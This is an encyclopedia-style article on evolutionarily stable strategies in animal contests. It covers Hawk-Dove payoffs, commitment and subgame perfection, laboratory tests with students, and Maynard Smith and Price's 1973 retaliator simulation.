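# Evolutionarily stable contest behavior and the selection of escalation commitments

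## The puzzle of limited fighting and the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy

Evolutionary game theory is the study of traits whose value to an individual depends on what other individuals do. It developed from a question about fighting, as when two males of the same species compete for a mate or territory that only one can have. Each may carry weapons that could maim the other. Biologists use the theory to work out which behaviors in such disputes can persist under natural selection.

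*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), the paper that launched the field, begins with three puzzling examples. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its unprotected side. The Arabian oryx has very long horns that point backward, so two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. The winner of such a fight gains mates, rank or territory and so leaves more offspring, which is why one would expect selection to have produced the deadliest weapons and the most ruthless use of them.

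In a 1983 review for the London Review of Books, Ridley retold a stranger case that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had described in a cichlid fish. Two males first threaten each other broadside, then grip each other by the mouth and pull. Sometimes one male turns to mouth-pulling a few seconds early, while its rival's flank is still exposed, but it always stops before biting. Ridley added that Lorenz had probably exaggerated how common such restraint is, though nobody doubted that it occurs.

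### The good of the species

Lorenz saw no puzzle, because he assumed that animals behave in ways that benefit their species. The biologist Julian Huxley held the same view. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) quotes Huxley's argument that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species".

Selection among individuals does nothing to keep fighting limited. If a male that bites is born into a species in which all fighting is harmless, he wins contests he would otherwise have lost and fathers more young, some of which inherit the habit. Biters outbreed their neighbors even though the species as a whole may suffer. Richard Dawkins called this "subversion from within". Selection between groups could preserve harmless fighting only if groups full of biters died out faster than biting spread within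 peaceful groups, but individuals turn over much faster than groups do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, selection between groups apparently had a significant effect in mathematical models only within a limited range of parameter values, and the "good of the species" tradition came to an abrupt halt in the 1960s.

Maynard Smith and Price wrote that group selection could still work in rather special circumstances, and later biologists revived a version of it that is in most cases mathematically equivalent to kin selection, the spread of a gene through its effects on relatives who carry copies of it. Kin selection can favor some restraint in fighting, since a very aggressive animal may injure its own brothers, but it doesn't explain why an animal would spare an unrelated opponent. So the two men looked for an explanation in which limited fighting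 benefits the individual fighter.

Maynard Smith and Price took their tools from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Biologists had tried it before. In 1961 Richard Lewontin treated a whole population as a player in a game against nature, which implicitly reintroduced the interest of the group. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, attribute the later success largely to the fact that Maynard Smith, Price and, before them, W. D. Hamilton applied the theory to the behavior of individuals instead.

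### Contests and payoffs

A contest is a dispute between two individuals over a resource that only one can hold, or that they could share only by not fighting. Escalation is a move from harmless tactics to ones that can seriously injure the opponent. A display is a ritualized, mostly harmless act, such as roaring, posturing or wrestling, that animals use in a contest instead of dangerous fighting. Maynard Smith used the word more narrowly, distinguishing displays, in which contact settles nothing and the more persistent animal wins, from "tournaments", in which two deer lock antlers and the stronger pushes the other back. Both are displays in the wider sense defined here.

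Payoffs are measured in expected future offspring. V is the value of winning the contest, and C is the cost of losing an escalated fight. For example, when two birds dispute a territory too small for both, the loser will still breed somewhere, probably in a poorer place. V is then the number of offspring a bird can expect in the contested territory minus the number it can expect in the poorer one. C is the reduction in an animal's expected offspring caused by injury.

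Suppose winning a prize adds V = 40 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts C = 100. The unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how they compare, but both figures must be on the same scale. Economists who apply game theory to people have to ask how much money is worth how much risk of death, and there is no agreed answer. For animals, an answer exists at least in principle, since food, delay and wounds all change the number of offspring. Maynard Smith regarded this as the main justification for applying game theory to animal contests.

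### The two conditions

A strategy, in this theory, is a rule for what an animal does in any situation in which it may find itself. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff to an animal that plays strategy J against an opponent that plays I. Then I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy J:

1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I), and
2. if E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Suppose nearly everyone in a population plays I. A rare mutant that plays J meets almost only I players, so it earns about E(J, I), while the residents earn about E(I, I). The first condition requires that the mutant earn no more than the residents. Economists know this as the condition for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

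The second condition applies when a mutant does exactly as well against residents as residents do against each other. Selection then favors neither type until mutants become common enough to meet one another. For the resident strategy to be stable, residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

Both conditions come out of one line of algebra. Let a fraction p of the population play I and the rest play J, and let animals meet at random. The average payoff to I minus the average payoff to J is

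p[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + (1 − p)[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

When mutants are rare, p is close to 1, so the first bracket determines the sign unless it is zero, in which case the second bracket does.

A small game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the first condition is not enough. The game has two strategies, and each player earns 1 unless both play the first strategy, in which case each earns 2. A population in which everyone plays the second strategy is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone deviant still earns 1. But selection does not remove the deviant, and once there are two deviants and they meet, they earn 2 each and their strategy can take over.

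Neutral stability is the weaker condition that results from replacing > with ≥ in the second line. A mutant then gains no advantage, but it may do as well as the residents, and its numbers can drift upward by chance. Suppose the prize is 40 and every animal in a population displays and would strike back if attacked. Two of them have equal chances of winning, so each averages 20. If a mutant displays in the same way but would never strike back, mutants and residents still average 20 against either type, because no animal attacks. Selection therefore cannot remove the mutant. Yet if enough mutants accumulate, an attacker that could never have spread in the original population will meet many opponents that do not strike back.

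An ESS is a demanding standard, but it does not always identify a single strategy. A game may have several ESSs, in which case the outcome depends on the population's history, or none, as in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy can also resist every rare mutant and yet be one that a population would never reach by small steps. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, therefore add a second test, convergence stability, which requires that selection lead the population back to the strategy after a small disturbance.

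### Frequency dependence and two kinds of mixture

The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy is needed because of frequency dependence: the payoff to a strategy changes with how common it and its rivals are. The oldest example concerns sex ratios. In 1930 R. A. Fisher asked why species such as the northern elephant seal, in which most males never mate, still produce about as many sons as daughters. He answered that when females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. When males outnumber females, the advantage reverses. Selection therefore pushes the ratio back to equality, even though fewer males would be enough to fertilize all the females.

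Fighting has the same structure. An animal that always attacks does well among animals that retreat and badly among other attackers, so when an injury reduces fitness more than winning the prize increases it, the population ends up with a mixture of the two types.

A mixture can take two forms. Suppose animals of some species attack in four contests out of ten. In a mixed strategy, every animal attacks with probability 0.4 in each contest. In a mixed population, four animals in ten always attack and the other six never do. If encounters are random, an opponent faces an attack 40% of the time in either case, and Maynard Smith allowed that a stable population could take either form. To tell them apart, a naturalist would have to follow the same individuals through many contests. The difference matters for commitment because only the mixed population contains animals that attack no matter whom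 they face.

### Selection compared with rational choice

None of this requires the players to think. The mathematician John Nash made the same point in his 1949 thesis, in a passage that was left out when the work was first published and is quoted in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005). There he derives his equilibrium from large populations of players who accumulate experience but need not understand the game. In biology, inheritance takes the place of experience. *Half a century of evolutionary games* (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023) repeats Maynard Smith's remark that game theory had, paradoxically, proved easier to apply to biology than to economics, and attributes this mainly to the fact that biologists need not assume a rational actor.

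Selection and rational choice often lead to the same behavior, but they work differently. A rational player picks the act with the best consequences from that moment on. Selection preserves or removes whole dispositions according to the effect they have had, on average over all occasions, on their bearers' number of offspring. A disposition can therefore survive even if it sometimes makes its bearer harm itself.

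Suppose an animal holds a feeding site worth 40 and threatens to fight for it. A rival of equal strength arrives and can either stay away or press its claim. If the rival presses, the holder can yield or fight. In a fight, each animal has an equal chance of gaining 40 or losing 100, for an average payoff of −30.

| What happens | Holder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays away | 40 | 0 |
| Rival presses, holder yields | 0 | 40 |
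| Rival presses, holder fights | −30 | −30 |

The holder benefits if the rival believes the holder will fight, because the rival's best reply is then to stay away. The holder keeps the site, and neither can gain by changing its behavior alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat that the holder would regret carrying out, because once the rival has pressed, yielding brings 0 and fighting brings −30. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed discarding such equilibria. His requirement, subgame perfection, is that every threatened action be worth carrying out if the moment for it comes. Econlib illustrates his argument with a firm that threatens newcomers to its markets with a price war. The newcomer reasons that the war would cost the firm more than it was worth, and enters. By the same reasoning, the rival should press and the holder should yield.

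A committed type is an agent that carries out a fixed course, such as escalation, even when backing down would serve it better. If the holder is committed to fighting, rivals can recognize this, and only one in ten presses anyway, the holder averages 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 30 = 33. A flexible holder, whom every rival knows to be flexible, averages 0. Selection would keep the committed type, even though each time it fights, yielding would have been better at that moment. But if rivals cannot tell the two types apart and press half the time against both, the committed holder averages 5 and the flexible one 20. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that the argument for commitment holds only if a readiness to fight changes what opponents do.

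Selection also does not reliably remove threats that fail Selten's test. André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, notes that selection can lead to subgame perfection under certain assumptions, for instance if players sometimes make errors, but need not. If no rival ever presses, holders who would fight and holders who would yield both get 40, so selection does not favor either. If rivals occasionally press by mistake, the holders who fight lose 30 each time by doing so. The same problem arises in most games with several stages. According to *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020), such games have no ESS of the whole game unless the equilibrium is strict, meaning that every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. An untested threat is thus often neutrally stable at best, and it can decay by drift.

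A contestant can also threaten without being committed to a fight by using brinkmanship, which means raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side yield. Suppose the holder and its rival shove each other on a narrow ledge, and every shove adds to the chance of a fight that neither can stop. The holder can win without ever choosing to fight if it keeps shoving for longer than the rival will tolerate. With the payoffs above, a rival that expects to get the site if nothing goes wrong should accept a total risk of up to 4/7, or about 57%, because at that point the expected gain (40 × 3/7) equals the expected loss (30 × 4/7). The holder's limit is the same, so the payoffs alone do not determine which one gives way.

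Ideas of this sort came out of the Cold War, when Thomas Schelling and others analyzed deterrence between nuclear powers, and Leimar and McNamara think it likely that they inspired Price's account of animals that answer force with force. Applied to evolution, they raise the question of whether selection keeps agents that are committed to escalate or agents that hold back, which is central to the models and experiments. Counting fights can't answer this question, because agents that rarely escalate may still be ready to do so if attacked. A population of holders who would all fight to the end looks entirely peaceful as long as no rival tests them.

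## Hawk and Dove, and how much fighting selection leaves

Hawk-Dove is the simplest model of a contest in which fighting is dangerous. It has two strategies. A Hawk always escalates and fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Many accounts credit the game to Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that the paper studied a different, more complicated model. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, used the two-strategy version to work out how often animals should escalate.

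### The payoff matrix

The game assumes that opponents are equally strong, meet at random and cannot tell in advance what the other will do. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize, worth V, while the other loses C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove gains V, and the Dove leaves unharmed with 0. Two Doves display until one gives up. Each is equally likely to win, and the model subtracts nothing for the display, so each averages V/2.

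With V = 40 and C = 100, an animal playing the strategy on the left earns:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −30 | V = 40 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 20 |

The best reply to a Hawk is therefore Dove, and the best reply to a Dove is Hawk.

### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Let p be the probability that an opponent plays Hawk. The average payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

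Dove: (1 − p)V/2

and Hawk's advantage over Dove is the difference between them, which simplifies to (V − pC)/2.

If V is greater than C, this advantage is positive whatever the opponents do, so the only ESS is to play Hawk every time. That is also the only ESS if V equals C. Hawks and Doves then do equally well against Hawks, but a Hawk earns V against a Dove, while a Dove earns only V/2, which satisfies the second condition for an ESS.

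If V is less than C, neither pure strategy is stable. Hawks do better than Doves when p is below V/C and worse when it is above. The ESS is to play Hawk with probability V/C. Every strategy earns the same against opponents who do this, so stability depends on the second condition. If a mutant plays Hawk with probability q, a resident does better against it than another mutant would by

(C/2)(V/C − q)²,

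which is positive for every q other than V/C. In the example, the difference is 18 if the mutant always plays Hawk and 8 if it always plays Dove.

Animals in the example therefore play Hawk 40% of the time. Both sides escalate in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests, one side does in 48%, and display settles the remaining 36%. Since each fight between Hawks ends in one injury, the expected loss from injury is 0.16 × 100 = 16 per contest. That leaves 24 of the original 40 for the two contestants, or 12 each. If all played Dove, they would average 20 each.

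### Why a population of Doves does not last

A single Hawk among Doves wins every contest and earns 40, while the Doves earn 20. Its descendants spread, and the payoffs change as Hawks become more common.

| Share of Hawks | Payoff to a Hawk | Payoff to a Dove | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 33 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 60% | −2 | 8 | 2 |
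| Almost all | −30 | 0 | −30 |

The population's average payoff falls as soon as Hawks appear and keeps falling as they spread. Selection among individuals still favors Hawks until they make up 40% of the population. When a Hawk takes a prize from a Dove, the total payoff doesn't change. Only fights between Hawks reduce it, and each Hawk bears just part of that loss.

If the population consists of lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves, the Hawks are committed types, and selection keeps them in the population. But they earn the same average payoff as the Doves, 12. Opponents can't recognize a Hawk before it attacks, so its commitment doesn't deter them.

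In this model, more dangerous weapons do less total damage because animals use them much less often. If C, the cost of an injury, rises to 200, only 20% of animals play Hawk, both sides escalate in 4% of contests, and the injury cost per contest falls from 16 to 8. If C falls to 50, 80% play Hawk, and the injury cost per contest rises to 32. If C falls below V, say to 30, every animal plays Hawk and gets an average payoff of 5.

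### Whether this counts as restraint

By 1987, biologists widely believed that models such as Hawk-Dove had explained limited fighting without appealing to the good of the group. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepted that animals in Hawk-Dove do not always fight as hard as they can, but argued that whether this counts as restraint depends on what one expected. Someone who expected every dispute to end in bloodshed will be impressed that 84% of contests in the example do not. But the model predicts a great deal of fighting compared with the best outcome for the population, which is no escalation.

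This seems right, and it limits what Hawk-Dove can explain. The snakes that wrestle without using their fangs are a poor fit for a model in which two animals in five go straight to their most dangerous tactics. For only 1% of contests to escalate, with both sides playing Hawk, an injury would have to reduce fitness ten times as much as the prize increases it.

Grafen also wrote that in Hawk-Dove and the simple war of attrition, a contest of persistence, the costs that contestants pay equal the value of winning. For Hawk-Dove this is not exact. Two Hawks meet with probability (V/C)², and the injury costs C, so the total expected cost is

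(V/C)² × C = V²/C.

In the example this is 16, well short of the prize of 40. The two are equal only when V = C.

In the stable population, losses from injury exactly cancel the advantage of escalating. A Hawk wins 80% of its contests and a Dove wins 30%, so playing Hawk brings an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 more in prizes per contest. A Hawk also has a 20% chance of an injury that takes away 100, so it loses an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 per contest. Some of the prize's value still remains, because Doves can settle contests with each other without injury.

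### One population and two

So far every animal has belonged to a single population whose members all meet one another. The outcome is very different if there are two populations and each animal meets only members of the other. Bargaining between buyers and sellers has this structure, since buyers don't bargain with buyers.

The usual way to model the change is with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In a single population with a share s of Hawks, the rate of change is

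ds/dt = ½ s(1 − s)(V − Cs).

If s drifts above V/C, the last bracket becomes negative and Hawks decline. If s drifts below V/C, they increase. The mixture corrects itself.

With two populations, whose shares of Hawks are s₁ and s₂, the equations are

ds₁/dt = ½ s₁(1 − s₁)(V − Cs₂)

ds₂/dt = ½ s₂(1 − s₂)(V − Cs₁).

Whether Hawks increase on one side now depends on how many there are on the other. Suppose both sides start at 40% Hawk, and the share among buyers rises to 45%. Buyers never meet each other, so this doesn't hurt the buyers who play Hawk. But sellers now meet more Hawks, so they do better playing Dove, and the share of Hawks among them falls. Hawk then does better for buyers, so their share rises further, which lowers the sellers' share again. The process ends with every buyer playing Hawk and every seller playing Dove.

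When all buyers play Hawk and all sellers play Dove, no one is injured, and the average payoff across both populations is 20, the same as among Doves. But buyers get 40 and sellers get 0. The arrangement is unfair but stable, because a seller who switched to Hawk would meet a Hawk every time and average −30. The reverse arrangement is equally stable, and which one arises depends on history. Members of a single species can reach a similar result if they base their behavior on a role, such as owner or intruder, that each of them sometimes occupies.

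### Laboratory tests

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 participants and one with 10. Each session had twenty periods of two minutes. The prize was worth 12 points, the cost of conflict was 18, and everyone received a further 3 points regardless of the outcome. Two Hawks therefore earned 0 each and two Doves earned 9 each. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove earned 3.

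The computer gave each participant a random starting action, labeled only A or B. Participants could then switch whenever they liked, while the screen showed their current payoff and their opponents' average choice. In ten periods, each person played against everyone else. In the other ten, the computer divided the same people into two fixed groups, and each person played only against the other group. Participants knew that both arrangements existed but were not told which was in force. Half the sessions began with one arrangement and half with the other.

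The theory predicts two-thirds Hawk in a single population. With two groups it predicts all Hawks on one side and none on the other, for an overall share of one half. Oprea and colleagues estimated the following values for the end of a period:

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
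| Gap in Hawk play between the two groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient, 0 if all earn the same) | 0% | 4% | 33% | 28% |

The predicted gap of 21 points in a single population is what chance alone would produce between two halves of a small group.

The single-population result was very close to the prediction, and play reached it within seconds. The two-population result moved only part of the way toward the prediction. Hawk play was still falling when the two minutes ended, so longer periods might have brought it closer. Both groups also played Hawk in a burst at the start of each two-population period, which Oprea and colleagues suggest may have been a kind of vendetta that faded as losses mounted.

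Behavior in the previous period also affected the outcome. The random starting actions sometimes put one group above two-thirds Hawk and the other below. When the group above two-thirds had also been the more hawkish one in the previous period, it remained more hawkish in 17 of 19 cases. When it had been the less hawkish one, the previous pattern returned in only 9 of 20 cases.

In the single-population periods, participants tended to specialize, with some playing mostly Hawk and others mostly Dove. The groups were therefore closer to a mix of Hawks and Doves than to a population in which everyone used the same mixed strategy.

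This is good evidence about the dynamics. Strategies spread through learning rather than reproduction, but the predictions require only that the strategy with the higher payoff become more common. It is much weaker evidence about fighting, since the worst outcome for a participant was earning nothing for a few seconds.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied the cases between the two extremes. They used the same payoffs with 144 participants in Düsseldorf and varied the share of a player's payoff that came from the other group rather than their own. Theory predicts that both groups will stay mixed when this share is below half and separate completely when it is above two-thirds. In between, one group should play only Hawk while the other still mixes.

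The groups stayed mixed when 40% or less of the payoff came from the other group. Their rates of Hawk play differed by at most 13 percentage points, although they played Hawk somewhat less than predicted. When the whole payoff came from the other group, the average gap was 93 percentage points. Results varied at intermediate shares. At 60%, three sessions showed clear separation and three looked much like a single population.

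Most of the remaining deviation at the top of the range came from the dovish groups, where almost 20% still played Hawk in several sessions. Benndorf and colleagues think these players were trying to overturn an arrangement that left them with the lowest payoff. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later ran an experiment with 48 variants of such games and again largely confirmed the theory, but also found systematic deviations.

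Both Hawk-Dove experiments showed participants how the whole opposing group was behaving, which people bargaining over houses cannot see. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, proved that two populations can each keep a mix of hawks and doves, with frequent clashes, if newcomers judge the other side from a few observations.

Suppose V/C is 0.4, and nearly all buyers play Hawk while nearly all sellers play Dove. A new buyer who observes two sellers, one of them a rare Hawk, will estimate that half of all sellers are Hawks. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so the buyer plays Dove. A new seller who observes only one buyer, a rare Dove, will play Hawk. Enough of these mistakes can undo the separation. According to Arigapudi and colleagues, this requires a suitable mixture of small and larger samples and a V/C that is not too close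 to one half. The separation therefore depends on good information as well as separate roles.

### The game of Chicken

Economists and political scientists know Hawk-Dove as Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Driving straight corresponds to Hawk and swerving to Dove. In both games, a player does best when only the opponent yields (a payoff of 40 in the example), next best when both yield (20), worse when only the player yields (0), and worst when neither yields (−30).

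The match holds only while V is less than C. If an injury lowers the payoff by 30, a Hawk that fights another Hawk gets 5 on average, which is more than it would get by yielding. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by escalating whatever the opponent does, but both would be better off if neither escalated.

Chicken and Hawk-Dove have the same payoffs, but people usually ask different questions about them. Discussions of Chicken tend to concern two particular players who reason about and try to influence each other, for instance by throwing a steering wheel out of the window. Hawk-Dove concerns the frequencies of strategies in a population, and its basic version gives players no way to make such a commitment. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to Chicken, but the basic game is an imperfect model of brinkmanship because each player makes a single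 choice and cannot raise the risk gradually.

### What the model leaves out

Hawk-Dove assumes that every fighter has a one-half chance of winning, but real opponents are rarely so equal. Grodwohl and Parker recount that Parker had watched male dung flies fight over females before the 1973 paper, and had noticed that one male was usually larger than the other or already in possession of the female.

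*Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* replaces the one-half chance of winning with a probability that rises with the difference in resource-holding potential (RHP), an individual's ability to win an all-out fight. This matters a great deal if animals know how their RHP compares with their opponent's. In the example, an animal that expects to win more than five fights in seven gains on average by fighting, even if its opponent is certain to play Hawk. But as Maynard Smith and Parker noted, if neither animal has any information about the difference, it cannot affect their choices, though it may decide who wins.

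In the model, the result of one contest also has no effect on the next. In many social animals, however, early fights establish who is dominant, and subordinates then give way. *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk-Dove game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) lists this pattern among the ways animals reduce aggression.

Memory can make the first fight more likely and later ones less so. Suppose two animals will meet ten times over prizes worth 40 each, and the loser of a first fight will always defer. Winning the first fight then secures all ten prizes, worth 400, which is far more than the 100 an injured animal loses, so both should escalate. The ten contests produce one injury, a loss of 100, whereas ten separate games of Hawk-Dove would produce an average loss of 160 from injuries.

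The model also fixes V and C in advance. Grafen objected that both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. An animal that cannot breed unless it wins has almost nothing to lose by fighting, which he called the desperado effect.

Finally, Hawk-Dove has only two levels of fighting, with nothing between a harmless display and an all-out attack. Maynard Smith and Parker analyzed an alternative, the graduated risk game, in which each animal chooses how far it is prepared to let a contest escalate. The danger rises until one animal suffers an injury or the more cautious one gives up. If C is greater than V, the ESS is again a mixture, this time of many different limits. Let x be the chance that both animals would come through unhurt if the contest went all the way to an animal's limit. The stable distribution of x has the density

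p(x) = ((a − 1)/2) x^((a − 3)/2), where a = C/V.

A contest stops at the lower of the two limits, and averaging over all pairs gives a probability of injury of exactly V/C. That is 40% in the example, compared with 16% in Hawk-Dove. The expected loss from injury is 0.4 × 100 = 40, the full value of the prize, so the equality that Grafen described holds here and contestants gain nothing on average. In this model, gradual escalation is more dangerous than a choice between display and all-out attack. Two Doves can no longer settle a dispute without risking injury, because each would gain by accepting slightly more risk than the other.

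## Retaliators and the first computer simulation of animal conflict

In Hawk-Dove, an attacked Dove can only leave. Many real animals fight back, and the theory began with this possibility. As Sigmund recounts, George Price submitted a paper to Nature in 1970 arguing that animals that retaliate could have an advantage in fights within their species. Maynard Smith saw the idea's merit but could not recommend publication because the manuscript was far too long for the journal. He then spent three months in Chicago, where he defined the ESS and applied it to a game between Hawks, Doves and Retaliators. When he wanted to cite Price, he found that Price had never published the idea and was working on something else, so the two wrote the 1973 paper together.

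### The simulation

Maynard Smith and Price treated a contest as a series of alternating moves. At each move an animal displays, attacks with dangerous tactics, or retreats and loses. Every dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an injured animal always retreats. They programmed five strategies:

- Mouse never attacks and flees from any attack before it can suffer an injury. It plays the part that Dove plays in later models.
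- Hawk attacks at every move until it wins or suffers an injury.
- Bully attacks an opponent that displays. If the opponent attacks, Bully switches to display, and it retreats after a second attack.
- Retaliator displays first and escalates only if the opponent does.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, but with a 5% chance at each opportunity it tries an unprovoked attack, or "probe". If the opponent strikes back, it returns to display. If the opponent doesn't, it keeps attacking.

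An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. It lost 2 points for each scratch, meaning an attack on it that caused no serious injury. Animals that avoided serious injury gained up to 20 more points if the contest was short. All were equally good fighters, and none remembered earlier contests.

The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. In one contest between two Prober-Retaliators, both displayed for eleven moves. The first then probed, the second struck back, and they went back to displaying. On its twentieth move the first probed again and the second retreated, which under the rules means the blow had injured it.

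Only the contests took place in the computer. Maynard Smith and Price worked out the course of evolution by hand from the average payoffs, which are shown here for the strategy on the left:

| | Against Hawk | Against Mouse | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator | Against Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
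| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 |

### Why Hawk fails and Retaliator holds

Each column describes a population in which nearly every opponent plays the same strategy. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, because every contest ends with an injury to one side. A Mouse never wins there, but it saves time by running away and averages 19.5. Bully also does better than Hawk in this population, so Hawk is not an ESS. Mouse is not an ESS either, since Hawk, Bully and Prober-Retaliator all earn more against Mouse than the 29.0 it earns against itself. A population of Bullies can be invaded by Hawks, Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators.

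In the Retaliator column, no strategy earns more than the 29.0 that Retaliators earn against each other. A Hawk earns 80 against a Mouse but averages −18.1 against a Retaliator, because it starts a fight with nearly even odds. Prober-Retaliator is also nearly stable, but Retaliator earns slightly more against it (23.1) than it earns against itself (21.9).

A Retaliator attacked by a Hawk would do better to flee. It averages −22.3 against a Hawk, the worst result of any strategy in the table against that opponent, but would average 19.5 by fleeing. It does worse even than another Hawk would, because the Hawk it faces always strikes the first dangerous blow. Retaliator is therefore a committed type, although its commitment takes effect only after an attack. The strategy persists because Hawks do so badly among Retaliators that Retaliators rarely meet one.

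A population of Retaliators has no escalated fights, which fits the wrestling snakes much better than the Hawk-Dove example, where both sides escalate in 16% of contests. With V = 40 and C = 100, two Retaliators average 20 each, while a Hawk that attacks Retaliators averages −30.

Retaliation can prevent escalated fights even when an injury does less harm than the prize is worth. If C falls to 30, every animal in the Hawk-Dove game should play Hawk. But a Hawk among Retaliators averages (40 − 30)/2 = 5, while the Retaliators still average 20. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) studied a general version of the five-strategy game without the advantage of striking first, and found that selection leads to Retaliator in this case too.

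Maynard Smith and Price thought the sharp line between harmless and dangerous tactics was realistic. They argued that it is probably easier for genes to stop a snake from using its fangs at all than to make it use them up to some exact intensity. They also used the model to predict that animals will threaten from a distance if any physical contact is dangerous. Cattle, for example, have dangerous horns and charge clumsily, and they do a lot of stamping, pawing and bellowing.

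### Changes that favor Hawk

The result survives moderate changes in the numbers, but Maynard Smith and Price described two large changes that would make Hawk stable.

One change to the payoffs is to score retreat the same as injury, so that every loser gets −100. This would describe a species in which a male fights once in his life and all his reproduction depends on the outcome, an extreme form of Grafen's desperado effect. The table shows why Hawk then wins. Two Retaliators each lose half their contests, so their average falls by 50, from 29 to −21. A Hawk that attacks Retaliators still averages −18.1, because the loser of such a fight was always injured and so already scored −100. Hawks can therefore invade. Once they are common, a Mouse among them averages −80.5 and a Hawk −19.5, so fleeing is no longer an advantage.

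The other change raises the chance of injury from each dangerous move from 10% to 90%. At 10%, a Hawk that strikes first wins 10 of 19 fights against a Retaliator, barely more than half. At 90% it wins 10 of 11. Counting only the prize and the injuries, the Hawk's average payoff is then about 45, well above the 29 that Retaliators earn from each other. The threat of retaliation no longer deters the Hawk, because its first strike usually injures the Retaliator before it can strike back.

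Maynard Smith and Price concluded that this change would make Hawk an ESS, but that does not follow from the rules they stated. A Mouse still escapes before it can be injured, so it still averages 19.5 against a Hawk, while two Hawks average at most −10. Mice could therefore invade. Hawk becomes stable only if the first blow also hits animals that would have fled, which may be what Maynard Smith and Price meant by "Pre-emptive Strike" policies. They expected such species to be rare because kin selection would work against weapons that dangerous.

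Lowering the payoff for an injury from −100 to −500 favors caution even more strongly. The lower payoff would suit a long-lived species whose members have many chances to mate.

### The tie between Mouse and Retaliator

The paper classed Retaliator as an ESS and added that Mouse does equally well in a population of Retaliators. These statements conflict under the formal definition given later in the paper. Mouse and Retaliator both earn 29.0 against Retaliator, so the definition's second condition applies, which requires Retaliator to do better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself. Both also earn 29.0 against Mouse, so Retaliator is only neutrally stable.

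The tie is not a coincidence of the simulation, because Mouse and Retaliator differ only in how they respond to an attack. As Mice accumulate by drift, aggressors do better and better. The payoffs to each strategy when it is rare in a mixture of Retaliators and Mice are:

| Share of Mice | Retaliator or Mouse | Prober-Retaliator | Bully | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 27 | 12 | −18 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 19 | −8 |
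| 30% | 29 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| 50% | 29 | 42 | 46 | 31 |

Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliator gains an advantage once Mice exceed 7% of the population. They gave no figures for the other two aggressors, but the same calculation gives thresholds of about 25% for Bully and 48% for Hawk.

The order matters because Prober-Retaliators can reduce the number of Mice before more aggressive strategies can invade. They take most of the prizes when they meet Mice, and a Mouse averages only 17.2 against them, while a Retaliator averages 23.1. As Prober-Retaliators spread and Mice become rarer, probing stops being worthwhile, because probing an animal that strikes back risks injury without any gain. Retaliators then take over again, and Mice can start to increase by drift once more. If no Prober-Retaliators arise by mutation while Mice are accumulating, the drift continues until Bullies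 can invade.

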